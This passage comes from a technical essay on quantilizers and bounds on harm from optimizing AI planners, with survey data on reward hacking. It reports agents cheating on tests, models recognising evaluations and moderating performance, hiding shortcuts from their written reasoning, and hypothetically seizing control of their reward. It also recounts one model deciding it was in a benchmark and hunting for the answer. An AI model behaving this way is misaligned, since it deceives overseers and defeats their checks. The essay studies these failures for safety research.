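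The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones, and Jones and colleagues didn't test it when that assumption is false. It would fail badly for a planner that proposes harm only in some special circumstance if no test request included that circumstance, because there would be no slightly raised probabilities of harm to extrapolate from.

### What harder optimization does to true performance

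Developers who can evaluate outcomes can also check how true performance changes as they optimize harder. In an early example, Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks.

| Environment | Human demonstrations | Flawed score | True performance | What reinforcement learning did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
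| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Length of the run plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty while the ball is between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

The quantilizers kept the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1% of the demonstrations. As this fraction, q, fell, the flawed score rose on Mountain Car and Hopper, as the theory predicts, but showed no clear trend on Video Pinball. On Hopper, true performance improved substantially only at the 1% setting.

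It's hard to tell whether hidden costs explain the weaker results on the other two tasks. The top 1% is about nine drives on Mountain Car and four games of pinball, which is very little to learn from. Carey points out that the theorem doesn't cover the errors that come from having only a sample of human behaviour and from imitating it imperfectly. Measuring the finished agent includes the effects of both errors, which is an advantage over relying on the proof.

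The same question for language models goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A *reward model* is a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues let a large reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized against the smaller ones, and tracked the score from the large one, which they treated as the true score. It rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in true score was close to

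$$d(\alpha - \beta d) \ \text{ for best-of-N}, \qquad d(\alpha - \beta \log d) \ \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

where α and β depend on things like the size of the smaller reward model.

In the best-of-N formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The score falls very slowly as the number of draws grows. If it peaks at 1,000 draws, the whole gain disappears only at about 50 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 draws and then confirmed it in an experiment with up to 60,000, so in this setting a formula based on a small test also described the effect of selecting from many more draws.

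A recent follow-up asks how far optimization can usefully go with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if a reward model learns from M comparisons, and D is the largest KL divergence allowed, the gain in true score is at most roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D, \log(pM)\}}.$$

Here σ is the spread of true scores, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once D reaches log(pM), optimizing harder can't raise this ceiling. More data raises it slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this with 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, and the best achievable true score did grow roughly like the square root of log M.

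Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, averaging several reward models reduces the damage from a faulty one. Averaging wouldn't help with an error that all the models share.

All of these results concern average quality, which rare disasters barely affect, so they are better evidence about when optimization stops helping than about when it becomes dangerous.

The general shape of such a curve might at least show that harder search is safe. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that seems to support this. As best-of-N draws more candidates, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. They state this for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which would include a harm rate. By this theorem, developers who saw the harm rate rise and then fall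 would know that it couldn't rise again.

That version of the theorem is too general. Suppose plans between the 80th and 95th percentiles of score are harmful because they use a crude exploit, the top 0.01% are harmful because they use a cleverer one, and all other plans are harmless. Best-of-N then has these harm rates:

| N | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 100 | 1.6% |
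| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

The harm rate changes direction twice as N increases, so developers who stopped measuring at N = 100 might think that harder search had made the planner safe. For best-of-N, the theorem holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the score rises. But that is an assumption about the hidden cost, and the quantilizer was supposed to work without such assumptions.

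The practical part of the work doesn't depend on this. Khalaf and colleagues use a sample of true rewards to find the value of N at which average performance peaks. They also test a softer rule, which picks randomly among the N candidates but favours those with higher scores. In one experiment, they made the score misleading only for its top 5% of answers. With a well-chosen amount of randomness, the softer rule beat ordinary best-of-N by about 10% from around 50 candidates onwards.

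Training can go wrong more suddenly. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on maths problems with another language model as the judge, and the true reward collapsed as the model learned to fool the judge. The training gradients grew at the same time, which could serve as a warning when the true reward is impractical to measure often.

### How often current agents cheat

Researchers now have a good deal of data on *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score without doing the intended task. By definition, the score overrates a plan that does this, so the plan has a hidden cost. The published rates are hard to compare because they have different denominators.

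The *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a rate for long tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) covers seven agents on machine-learning tasks that contain optional shortcuts. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), Gui gave coding models 20 tasks from large software projects, with the solutions removed, and checked whether they tried to find the answers instead of working them out.

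| Source | Cheating | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| METR | At least 16% | Successful runs on tasks requiring eight hours or more |
| *BAITBENCH* | 20.8% to 76.1%, depending on the model | All judged runs |
| *BAITBENCH*, Kimi K2.5 only | 46.8% | Runs that produced at least one experiment |
| Gui, FFmpeg and LLVM tasks | 42 of 80 | Pairs of a model and a task, with three runs each |

Kimi K2.5's cheating rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. The model cheated in 20.8% of its 178 runs, but in 99 of them it never ran an experiment. All the cheating was in the other 79 runs (44% of the total), so the rate among those was about 47% (20.8% / 0.44). This is a real example of the quantilizer theorem's worst case, in which every bad run is in the fraction q of runs that is kept, and the rate rises by a factor of exactly 1/q.

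Gui's count has a different complication. A pair counts if any of its three runs included an attempt, so the share of runs with an attempt could be anywhere from about 18% to 53%. (The 42 pairs leave out one model that only searched through installed packages on a build problem, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering.)

*Countdown-Code* (2026) argues for counting only solutions that pass the visible tests, because a model that fails every test would otherwise look perfectly honest. The resulting rate is suitable for comparing models, and it is also the right rate for an agent that discards failures, which is a quantilizer whose q is the pass rate. But E_π[c] in the theorem is an average over everything the planner proposes, so using the rate among passing solutions in its place and then dividing by the pass rate counts the same selection twice.

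Other studies use different denominators. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which covers 20,111 agents in 17 experiments, counts one agent for every session that submitted work and excludes sessions that failed. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines complete records of models attempting cybersecurity tasks. Every model attempted to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as capability increased. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases.

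At these rates the quantilizer's bound is mostly vacuous. If 16% of proposals cheat, the bound on the probability of cheating exceeds 1 for any q below 0.16. Cheating can also make the score hard to interpret. METR's estimate of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can handle ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how one treats the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

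Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in Gui's tests, with no attempts in 60 runs apart from the same kind of package search. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% on its rate. But the 60 runs cover only 20 tasks, and three runs on one task are likely to go the same way. Counting tasks raises the upper limit to about 15%. So even the best current result is compatible both with a rate of zero and with one thousands of times higher than one in a million.

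Asking a planner not to cheat doesn't dependably lower the rate. Half of the *BAITBENCH* runs had a prompt that told the agent to avoid strategies that wouldn't generalize, and this didn't reliably help. A table in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives a rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer likely intended. However, Gui cites audits in which prompts that named the forbidden sources of answers reduced cheating.

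### Whether a measured rate can be relied on

Evaluators can count only the harms they notice. If they catch half of all harmful proposals, they need twice as many tests to support the same bound. If they never catch some kind of harm, no number of tests will help, and the quantilizer might still make it 1/q times more common. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that a model can hide a message in ordinary text or images so well that nobody could find it by inspection. Other harms may be easy to recognize but take ten years to appear.

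The natural reply is to measure the planner's harm rate only on tasks where outcomes appear quickly and people can check them thoroughly, such as writing code that runs in a sealed environment. This seems right, but it excludes tasks like designing a cure for a disease, which were the reason for using a strong planner.

A measured harm rate also holds only for the planner, search effort and tasks in the test. Gui found that models rarely tried to cheat on easy problems and that more models tended to try on harder ones. A test on easier tasks than the agent will face could therefore understate the rate by a large factor.

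A planner's test result partly carries over when its search effort changes. Once a planner has passed its test, it can serve as the trusted base, and the K/q bound applies to any planner whose density ratio to it is limited. Suppose a planner that returns the best of 100 drafts has a harm rate of at most one in a million. Taking the best of 1,000 drafts is the same as taking the best of ten outputs from the tested planner, so the new harm rate is at most one in 100,000. Retraining usually gives no such limit on the density ratio, so a retrained planner needs a new test.

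More troublingly, the planner may recognise the test. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warns that capable models may moderate their performance on evaluations. If a planner recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in all of those, only one test in a hundred is informative, and the number of proposals needed rises from 3 million to 300 million. If it recognises every test and behaves well each time, its harm rate cannot be measured this way, however many proposals are tested.

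The measured harm rate can also be too high, since a model that cheats because it thinks it's taking a test might cheat less in real use. In one of Gui's transcripts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasons that it is probably in a benchmark, that people often build benchmarks by copying a whole project, and that the solution may still be in the files. It then searches for the solution.

Quantilizers allow an unusual way round this problem. With q = 0.01, the planner generates about 100 proposals for each one the agent carries out, and evaluators could check a random sample of all 100 during ordinary use. The planner generates them for a real task, before anyone has decided which to use and which to check, so its output can't depend on which proposals will be checked. But the evaluators would have to judge what unused plans would have done, and they would again miss harms that appear only when a plan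 is carried out.

Evaluators cannot trust a planner's written reasoning when they judge its plans, because the planner can take a shortcut without mentioning it. If developers penalized a planner for discussing shortcuts, for example, it might learn to leave them out of its reasoning but keep taking them. An evaluator who relied on the reasoning would then wrongly conclude that the planner had improved.

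AISI found that models often cheated without discussing it in their reasoning. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI responds by looking at actions as well as reasoning, using a monitor that reads the whole record and people who review transcripts. This is a sensible way to count cheating that leaves traces, though AISI expects it to become less effective as models improve.

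### Agreement between several planners

Kalai and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require anyone to detect harm. *Consensus sampling* uses k models, of which at least s are safe, and nobody needs to know which ones. It works like this:

1. Choose one of the k models at random and draw a plan from it.
2. Find the probability that each of the k models gives to that plan.
3. Accept the plan with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
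4. If the plan is rejected, start again. After R failed rounds, abstain, which means returning nothing.

Suppose there are three planners, two of them safe, and s = 2. If all three give a plan the same probability, the method always accepts it. Now suppose the unsafe planner proposes a particular harmful plan 30% of the time, and each safe planner proposes it once in a million times. The two smallest probabilities average 10⁻⁶ and all three average about 0.1, so the method accepts the plan about once in every 100,000 times it draws it. It draws the plan in about a tenth of rounds, so the chance of drawing and accepting it in a given round is about one in a million, the same as the chance that a safe planner proposes it.

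Over R rounds, the probability of a harmful output is at most R times the average harm rate of the s safest models. This holds however harm is defined, even for harms nobody has thought of. An attacker would have to corrupt more than k − s of the models in the same way to plant a harmful plan for some special circumstance.

A quantilizer could use the accepted plans as its base. Let ε be the average harm rate of the s safest planners and Z the chance that a single round accepts a plan. Accepted plans are then harmful at most ε/Z of the time, so

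$$E_Q[c] \le \frac{\varepsilon}{Zq}$$

if each harm has a cost of 1. With ε at one in a million, Z = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the bound is one in 1,000. Someone still has to know that ε is low for at least s of the planners, but a single planner that hides its harmful proposals from evaluators no longer ruins the guarantee.

How often the method abstains depends on the overlap between the safe planners. To calculate the overlap, take the smaller of the two probabilities they give each plan and add these up over all plans. With three planners and an overlap of 0.2, each round accepts a plan at least 10% of the time, so the method abstains after ten rounds at most 35% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the bound on harm to 44 times the safe planners' average.

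The overlap may be tiny for long plans, because two planners will word the same idea differently. If the overlap fell by 1% with each word, it would be about 0.00004 for a 1,000-word plan, and the method would almost always abstain. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to suit narrow outputs better, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

In Kalai and colleagues' experiment with 30 image prompts, two sources made ordinary images and a third hid a 20-digit card number in each of its images. Picking a source at random would return a doctored image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round but returned an image for every prompt with four. They call this a sanity check because they made the third source very simple. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tracks acceptance probabilities after failed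 rounds and uses them to exclude models that look unsafe for the task.

Consensus sampling does not protect against a mistake that the planners share. If developers train all the planners on the same faulty score, the planners may well learn the same exploit, and the method accepts plans that all of them are likely to propose. Training them on different scores would make a shared exploit less likely, but the planners' proposals would probably also overlap less, so the agent would abstain more often.

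## Whether a model of human behaviour can judge plans no human has made

Several of the guarantees so far depend on the probability that a trusted human would have made the plan the planner proposes. We need this probability to find K in the K/q bound and to decide which proposals to accept in rejection sampling. Human records supply it for common plans, but the only figure available for a plan no human has ever made is an imitator's estimate.

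The choice between the views depends largely on how good that estimate is. If it is roughly right even for very strange plans, a trusted distribution can limit a strong planner by a calculable amount. But if it can be a million times too high for exactly the plans a planner would find, the same bounds limit harm relative to the imitator but not relative to people. One would then have to measure the planner's harm rate directly or go without a guarantee.

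### What an imitator's uncertainty consists of

In 2019, a participant in an online discussion of quantilizers asked where the base distribution would come from in practice. A very good imitator would predict one human action with near certainty. A poor one would spread its probability over more actions, but mostly because of its own errors.

Suppose the imitator gives plan X a probability of 99%, and the other 1% goes to plans that all score higher than X. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer still picks X 90% of the time, so it does little more than copy the human. With q = 0.01, it picks only from the other 1%. If half of that 1% is plans the human might have made and half is the imitator's error, the human's safety record is no evidence about half of the quantilizer's picks.

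The summary's writer admitted to having no great answer, but pointed out that people often pass over a plan because it didn't occur to them, not because they judged it bad. One could therefore ask the imitator what the human would do under many slightly different conditions, such as with the options in another order, in a warmer room, or just after thinking of a random word. The spread of plans would then come from the human. The writer also noted that this can backfire, since changing the temperature makes a decision about whether to wear a jacket worse.

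This seems reasonable for familiar decisions. It helps less with novel plans, because a person who wouldn't think of a plan under any of these conditions still has zero probability of choosing it, and the imitator still has to predict that correctly.

Another participant proposed leaving humans out and weighting each action by how little impact it has. The suggested measure was attainable utility, which tracks how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Someone asked what this adds over subtracting an impact penalty from the score. The proposer answered that the agent would also be mild inside its own algorithm, which might prevent trouble from optimizers that arise there. However, the proposer hadn't thought much about how the agent would behave.

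A base distribution that gives less weight to higher-impact plans needs no model of people, but it has no safety record. The weights also have to fall very steeply as impact rises, because there may be far more high-impact plans than low-impact ones. Suppose there are a thousand low-impact plans and a billion high-impact ones, and each high-impact plan gets a thousandth of the weight of a low-impact one. The high-impact plans together still have 99.9% of the probability. To reduce their share to one in a million, each would need a trillionth of the weight of a low-impact plan. Since most low-impact plans achieve nothing, q would also have to be very small for the agent to be useful.

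### Why an accurate imitator can be wrong about rare plans

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) treat the problem most thoroughly in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025. They start from the fact that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be very far from C.

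Training an imitator on human data keeps the divergence of the humans from the imitator small, and a KL penalty does the same for the divergence of the planner from the imitator. Safety depends on the divergence of the planner from the humans, which neither the training nor the penalty limits.

In their example, the trusted coin never lands heads. The imitator has learned a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the planner uses that same coin. The planner's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the trusted coin's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.005 nats. But the planner's divergence from the trusted coin is infinite, because the planner's coin sometimes lands heads and the trusted coin never does.

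A quantilizer makes this worse. If heads scores higher than tails and q = 0.005, the top fraction q of the imitator's distribution is all heads, so the quantilizer lands heads every time. If heads is harmful, the imitator's harm rate is 0.005, and dividing it by q gives a bound of 100%, which is correct but rules nothing out. Using the trusted coin's harm rate instead would wrongly give a bound of zero.

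Ordinary training does little to stop an imitator from giving small probabilities to things humans never do. If those probabilities total one in a million, they add only about a millionth of a nat to the loss per prediction. But giving zero probability to something a human then does makes the loss infinite. To minimize its expected loss, an imitator that is unsure should give everything a little probability.

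### Simple behaviour after an unprecedented event

Cohen and colleagues work out how much probability an ideal imitator assigns to a harmful plan if it uses *Solomonoff induction*, a mathematical ideal of prediction. This method considers every computer program that might describe how the humans behave, and starts by giving a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. It then raises the weights of programs that predict the data well, lowers the others, and uses the weighted average of their predictions.

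Now let E be some event that has never happened before but is easy to describe. One of their examples of an event is that the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House. The proof goes like this:

1. Take any program that describes the humans. Write a second program that behaves identically until E happens and from then on maximizes the score.
2. The second program is longer by at most Δ bits, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
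3. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. When E happens for the first time, the switching programs together still hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.

Write γ̂ for the imitator's distribution and π* for the score-maximizing policy that the switching programs follow. After E,

$$\hat\gamma(a) \;\ge\; 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a) \quad \text{for every plan } a.$$

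The KL divergence of π* from the imitator is therefore at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, however safe the humans in the data were. The theorem is about KL divergence, but this inequality also caps the density ratio at 2^Δ. So limiting the density ratio doesn't solve this problem, though it does deal with rare harms when the base really is human.

The extra length is

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,p) + d,$$

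where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. The constant d covers a search routine and a few "if" statements. In the last K term, v is a target value just below the best achievable score, and p is the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. That number may look impossible to write down briefly, but the proof allows it to be round. If the history contained a trillion bits of surprise, something like 50 bits are enough to specify p to within a factor of two, and each further bit roughly halves the remaining error.

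A planner can imitate humans until E occurs and then switch, with almost no penalty before the switch, so E need not have happened already. In the case that worries Cohen and colleagues, the score is a stream of rewards. They make the fairly strong assumption that the only way to keep the score near its maximum is to take control of the reward and stop people from interfering.

More human data helps very little. The amount of data doesn't appear in Δ, and it matters only because a larger dataset already contains more of the simple events, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They illustrate this by comparing the simplest new event of your last month with that of your second month of life. They add that developers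 of self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The proof of this second result uses the event that the clock reaches some time T. Reaching step 10¹⁰⁰, for example, is new and takes few bits to describe, but no real agent will run that long. The result guarantees that simple new events never run out, but not that one will come soon, so more data could help an agent with a limited lifetime more than the theorem suggests.

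Limiting *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes, is worse than limiting KL divergence. With a total variation limit of 0.01, the agent can move 1% of its probability to the highest-scoring plan, even if the imitator is perfect and no human would ever carry out that plan. A KL limit at least rules out any plan to which the base gives zero probability.

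### What this means for a quantilizer

Cohen and colleagues cite quantilization as closely related to their subject, and their inequality applies to it directly. Let W be the total probability that the imitator gives to plans scoring above v. If π* is one such plan, W is at least 2^(−Δ). These plans are at the top of the ranking, so the quantilizer keeps them first, and

$$P(\text{score above } v) \;=\; \min\left(1, \frac{W}{q}\right) \;\ge\; \min\left(1, \frac{2^{-\Delta}}{q}\right).$$

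When q is at or below 2^(−Δ), the quantilizer picks only near-maximal plans. If those plans are harmful and no human would make them, the quantilizer's harm rate is 100% while the human rate is zero. The quantilizer theorem still holds, because the imitator's harm rate is at least 2^(−Δ), and dividing that by q gives a bound of at least 1.

Here is the minimum probability that the quantilizer picks a near-maximal plan, for three values of Δ.

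| q | Δ = 10 bits | Δ = 20 bits | Δ = 40 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.001% | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.001 | 98% | 0.1% | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 95% | 0.0001% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |

The derivation assumes that a plan is a complete set of responses to whatever might happen, fixed in advance and scored by its predicted average result. The theorem guarantees a high average, not a high score in every case. The derivation also assumes that the imitator generates each plan by drawing one of its candidate programs and using that program to determine every response. A simple unprecedented event must have just happened, or the plan must be able to wait for one. Concluding that a plan with a near-maximal score is harmful requires a further assumption.

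Nobody knows Δ for a realistic case. A search routine and a description of E could easily take several hundred bits, and 2⁻³⁰⁰ is about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. A quantilizer that takes the best of a million samples from the imitator selects from roughly the top 10⁻⁶ of the distribution, a vastly larger fraction. The theorem is therefore little cause for concern with such an agent, and the pessimistic reading of it seems too strong.

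A planner can get there much more easily, because if each word of a 1,000-word plan is on average twice as likely under the planner as under the imitator, the whole plan is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. The K/q bound includes both the planner's selection and the quantilizer's, so log₂K + log₂(1/q) has to stay below Δ, and well below it for a low chance of harm. Rejection sampling doesn't avoid this limit, because it reproduces the imitator's errors.

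### The silent teacher

To test whether real models behave at all like the ideal one, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The language model Mixtral, in the version trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's base. A second model rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

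The researchers first tried the usual KL penalty on each token but couldn't tune it, because either a high-scoring strategy made the penalty irrelevant or the agent learned nothing. So they built a network that cannot exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and gradually raised the budget during training to 10 or 20 nats. They ran three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

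The agents learned to send empty lines. An empty line from the teacher usually leads to an empty line from the student, which the rating model scores as neutral, or 0.5. Because empty lines are short, a conversation made of them has room for many replies. The first few empty lines used most of the budget. After that, the base model assigned high probability to more empty lines, so continuing used almost none of it. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies.

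GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base against 20-nat agent | Base, 88.7% | Base, 96.0% |
| Base against 10-nat agent | Base, 84.7% | Base, 71.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat agent | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats allows an average log density ratio of 10, which corresponds to a ratio of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to lines like "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent is further from the people behind the data than from the model of those people.

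This seems likely, but it is a guess about the data, which they didn't count. Mixtral was trained on documents, which contain broken transcripts and stray blank lines. Silent teachers may be that common in the text, though not in classrooms. The imitator would then predict the text accurately but still be a bad substitute for trusted humans.

They also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budget, which halves the average divergence per token. The teacher still gave empty replies about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20. The total divergence over a whole plan is therefore a better measure than the average per token, which can make a large change look small.

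The experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent found and amplified a simple behaviour, silence, that the base model hadn't ruled out. But the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple because it is optimal, and silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that both the base model and the training were too weak to show the full failure.

### From ideal predictors to trained networks

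There is some reason to expect trained networks to share the problem, since they train on the same objective that an ideal Bayesian imitator satisfies and seem to favour simple patterns. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites several studies of this simplicity bias and treats agents built on Solomonoff induction as an idealization of it. Cohen and colleagues also argue that if extremely careful and open-minded reasoning goes wrong here, one should be wary of systems that approximate it more and more closely.

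An important step in the proof doesn't carry over to a network, though. The ideal imitator includes programs that run a huge search for the highest-scoring policy and then predict that the human will follow it. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each word and can't run that search, so it may assign an elaborate harmful plan a probability far below 2^(−Δ). If a planner writes a 1,000-word plan with near certainty and the network gives each word a probability of one in eight, the density ratio is 2³⁰⁰⁰, or 3,000 bits, whereas silence needed only about 14.

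On this account, a trained imitator would let through simple harmful plans and exclude complicated ones. That would be some protection, but it would also exclude complicated good plans, including the cure that was the reason for using a strong planner. No theorem guarantees that a network's estimates will be low for unfamiliar plans, and they might be too high or too low by any factor.

In an online discussion, one reader objected that staying near human behaviour works only until one wants something that people can't do. The reader argued that goals may generalize further than behaviour, since a person can sensibly reward an agent for winning at chess or curing malaria even if no human would try the steps it takes. Another reader replied that if past rewards are a good enough guide to rewards in a new situation, past behaviour is probably a good enough guide to normal behaviour there. The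 objection seems right that staying near human behaviour limits what an agent can achieve. But quantilizers are meant for cases where the score can't be trusted on strange plans, so the objection removes the need for an imitator only where the score can be trusted on them.

Another suggestion was to require plans to look normal at several scales, both word by word and in summary. A summary of the silent conversations would be strange enough for this check to flag. It is an open question whether the check would still work against a planner trained to get past it.

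The industry practice that the work criticized has partly changed. The version published in 2025 still says that all cutting-edge language models train with a KL penalty towards a predictive base, but some developers now leave the penalty out. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for reasoning models, justifies leaving it out because such models move far from their starting point anyway. For planners trained without the penalty, an imitator's errors matter only if someone adds the imitator back as a check.

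### Imitators that ask for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had designed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its candidate models of the human. This one gives each action the *lowest* probability that any still-plausible model gives it. Where the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the human to act.

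Their toy example is a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. There are 531,441 possible models of the agent's taste. At one point, the plausible models gave one recommendation probabilities from 11% to 44%. The true probability was 22%, and the imitator used the lowest estimate, 11%. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, or roughly 4% of the requests for a recommendation, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

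If the true model of the human is among the plausible ones, this imitator never gives any action a higher probability than the human does. That is exactly what a quantilizer needs. Write γ_min for the imitator's probabilities and let asking for help rank below every plan, so that it takes up whatever probability is left. Then

$$Q(a) \;\le\; \frac{\gamma_{\min}(a)}{q} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma(a)}{q},$$

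and the original bound of E_γ[c]/q holds relative to the actual humans. For a single choice, any harm the human does when asked adds at most another E_γ[c]. The trusted coin's imitator, for instance, could never land heads.

The guarantee depends on a setting α, which determines how unlikely a model can become before the imitator drops it. The probability that the imitator ever drops the true model is at most α divided by that model's starting weight. In the toy example, α was 10⁻¹⁴, so this bound is about five in a billion. But with a smaller α, the imitator keeps more models and queries the human more often. Nobody knows the starting weight of the true model of a real person, so choosing α well would be partly guesswork. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also concede that often no candidate model will match the real human exactly, in which case the proofs don't apply.

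Their theorem on asking shows that the sum, over all time, of the cubes of the asking probabilities is finite. An imitator can still ask forever at a falling rate. For example, one that asks with probability 1/√t at step t meets this condition and asks about 2,000 times in the first million steps. The numerical limit is also extremely loose. It is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for the toy example, so the 487 requests are far better than the theorem guarantees.

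A separate theorem limits the probability of bad events over the imitator's whole run. With the toy example's settings, it rules anything out only if the probability of the human causing the event is below one over a number with more than 10¹⁹ digits.

Cohen and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator with practical amounts of computation. Training several networks and taking the lowest probability might be a step towards it, but the researchers are reluctant to endorse that where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the plausible models. Long plans would also be a problem. If disagreement among the plausible models gave the imitator a 1% chance of asking at each word, it would get through a 1,000-word plan without asking in only about one of every 23,000 attempts.

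Asking for help doesn't get the planner's plan approved either, because the human then acts in the planner's place and does what a human would do. For a plan that no human would make, γ_min is zero whenever the guarantee holds, so this imitator rejects the plan whether it would be disastrous or beneficial. Cohen and colleagues expect the method to allow only "decently-superhuman performance".

Other recent work relies only on whether the *situation* is unfamiliar, which avoids estimating the human probability of each plan. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) starts from a problem with two untried actions, one leading to lasting high reward and the other to lasting low reward. An agent on its own can't tell which is which, but the paper's agent can ask a mentor and transfer what it learns to similar situations. The paper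 builds on *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), which looked for conditions under which an agent can provably avoid irreparable harm.

Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both go to zero. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the total shortfall after T steps grows like T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), so reducing the average shortfall tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps when n = 1 and 10²² times as many when n = 10. The proof also requires a similarity measure that reliably identifies which situations call for the same action. Finding one that works for novel plans is close to the original problem of judging those plans.

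Ebtekar and Cohen use the troublesome property of Bayesian predictors as a safeguard. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as some large negative number −L. After an unprecedented event, programs that predict rewards of −L from then on still have some weight, for the same reason that the switching programs did. If these programs have a millionth of the total weight and L is ten million, the agent's expected value falls to about −9. The agent hands control to a mentor when its expected value is below −1. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimizing part of the agent never triggers a simple kind of event before a mentor has triggered it.

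The agent also hands control to its mentors at random times to learn from them, and these periods become rare only slowly. Under the schedule in the proof, with a discount factor of 0.99 (looking about 100 steps ahead), mentors would be in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and 26% around the billionth. The safety proof covers events that a short program can recognize, so the optimizing part could still be the first to cause a harm that takes a long description.

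## Whether limited optimization at each step keeps the whole plan limited

Most planners build a plan out of many smaller choices. A language model writes it word by word, and an agent often chooses its next action only after seeing the result of its last one. So a designer has to decide whether the quantilizer should choose between whole plans or between single steps. Choosing between steps takes much less computation, since two samples of the next step are enough for mild selection at q = 0.5. But the theorem's limit then applies to each step, and a plan made of ordinary steps can still be very unusual.

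### How selection multiplies over steps

Suppose the quantilizer keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution at each of T steps. Each step becomes at most 1/q times likelier than the base would make it in the same situation. A plan's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the density ratio for the whole plan can be as high as

$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^T = q^{-T}.$$

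With q = 0.5 at each of 20 steps, a plan can become up to 2^20, or about a million, times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Selection also compounds this way over rounds of training, but here it compounds within a single plan.

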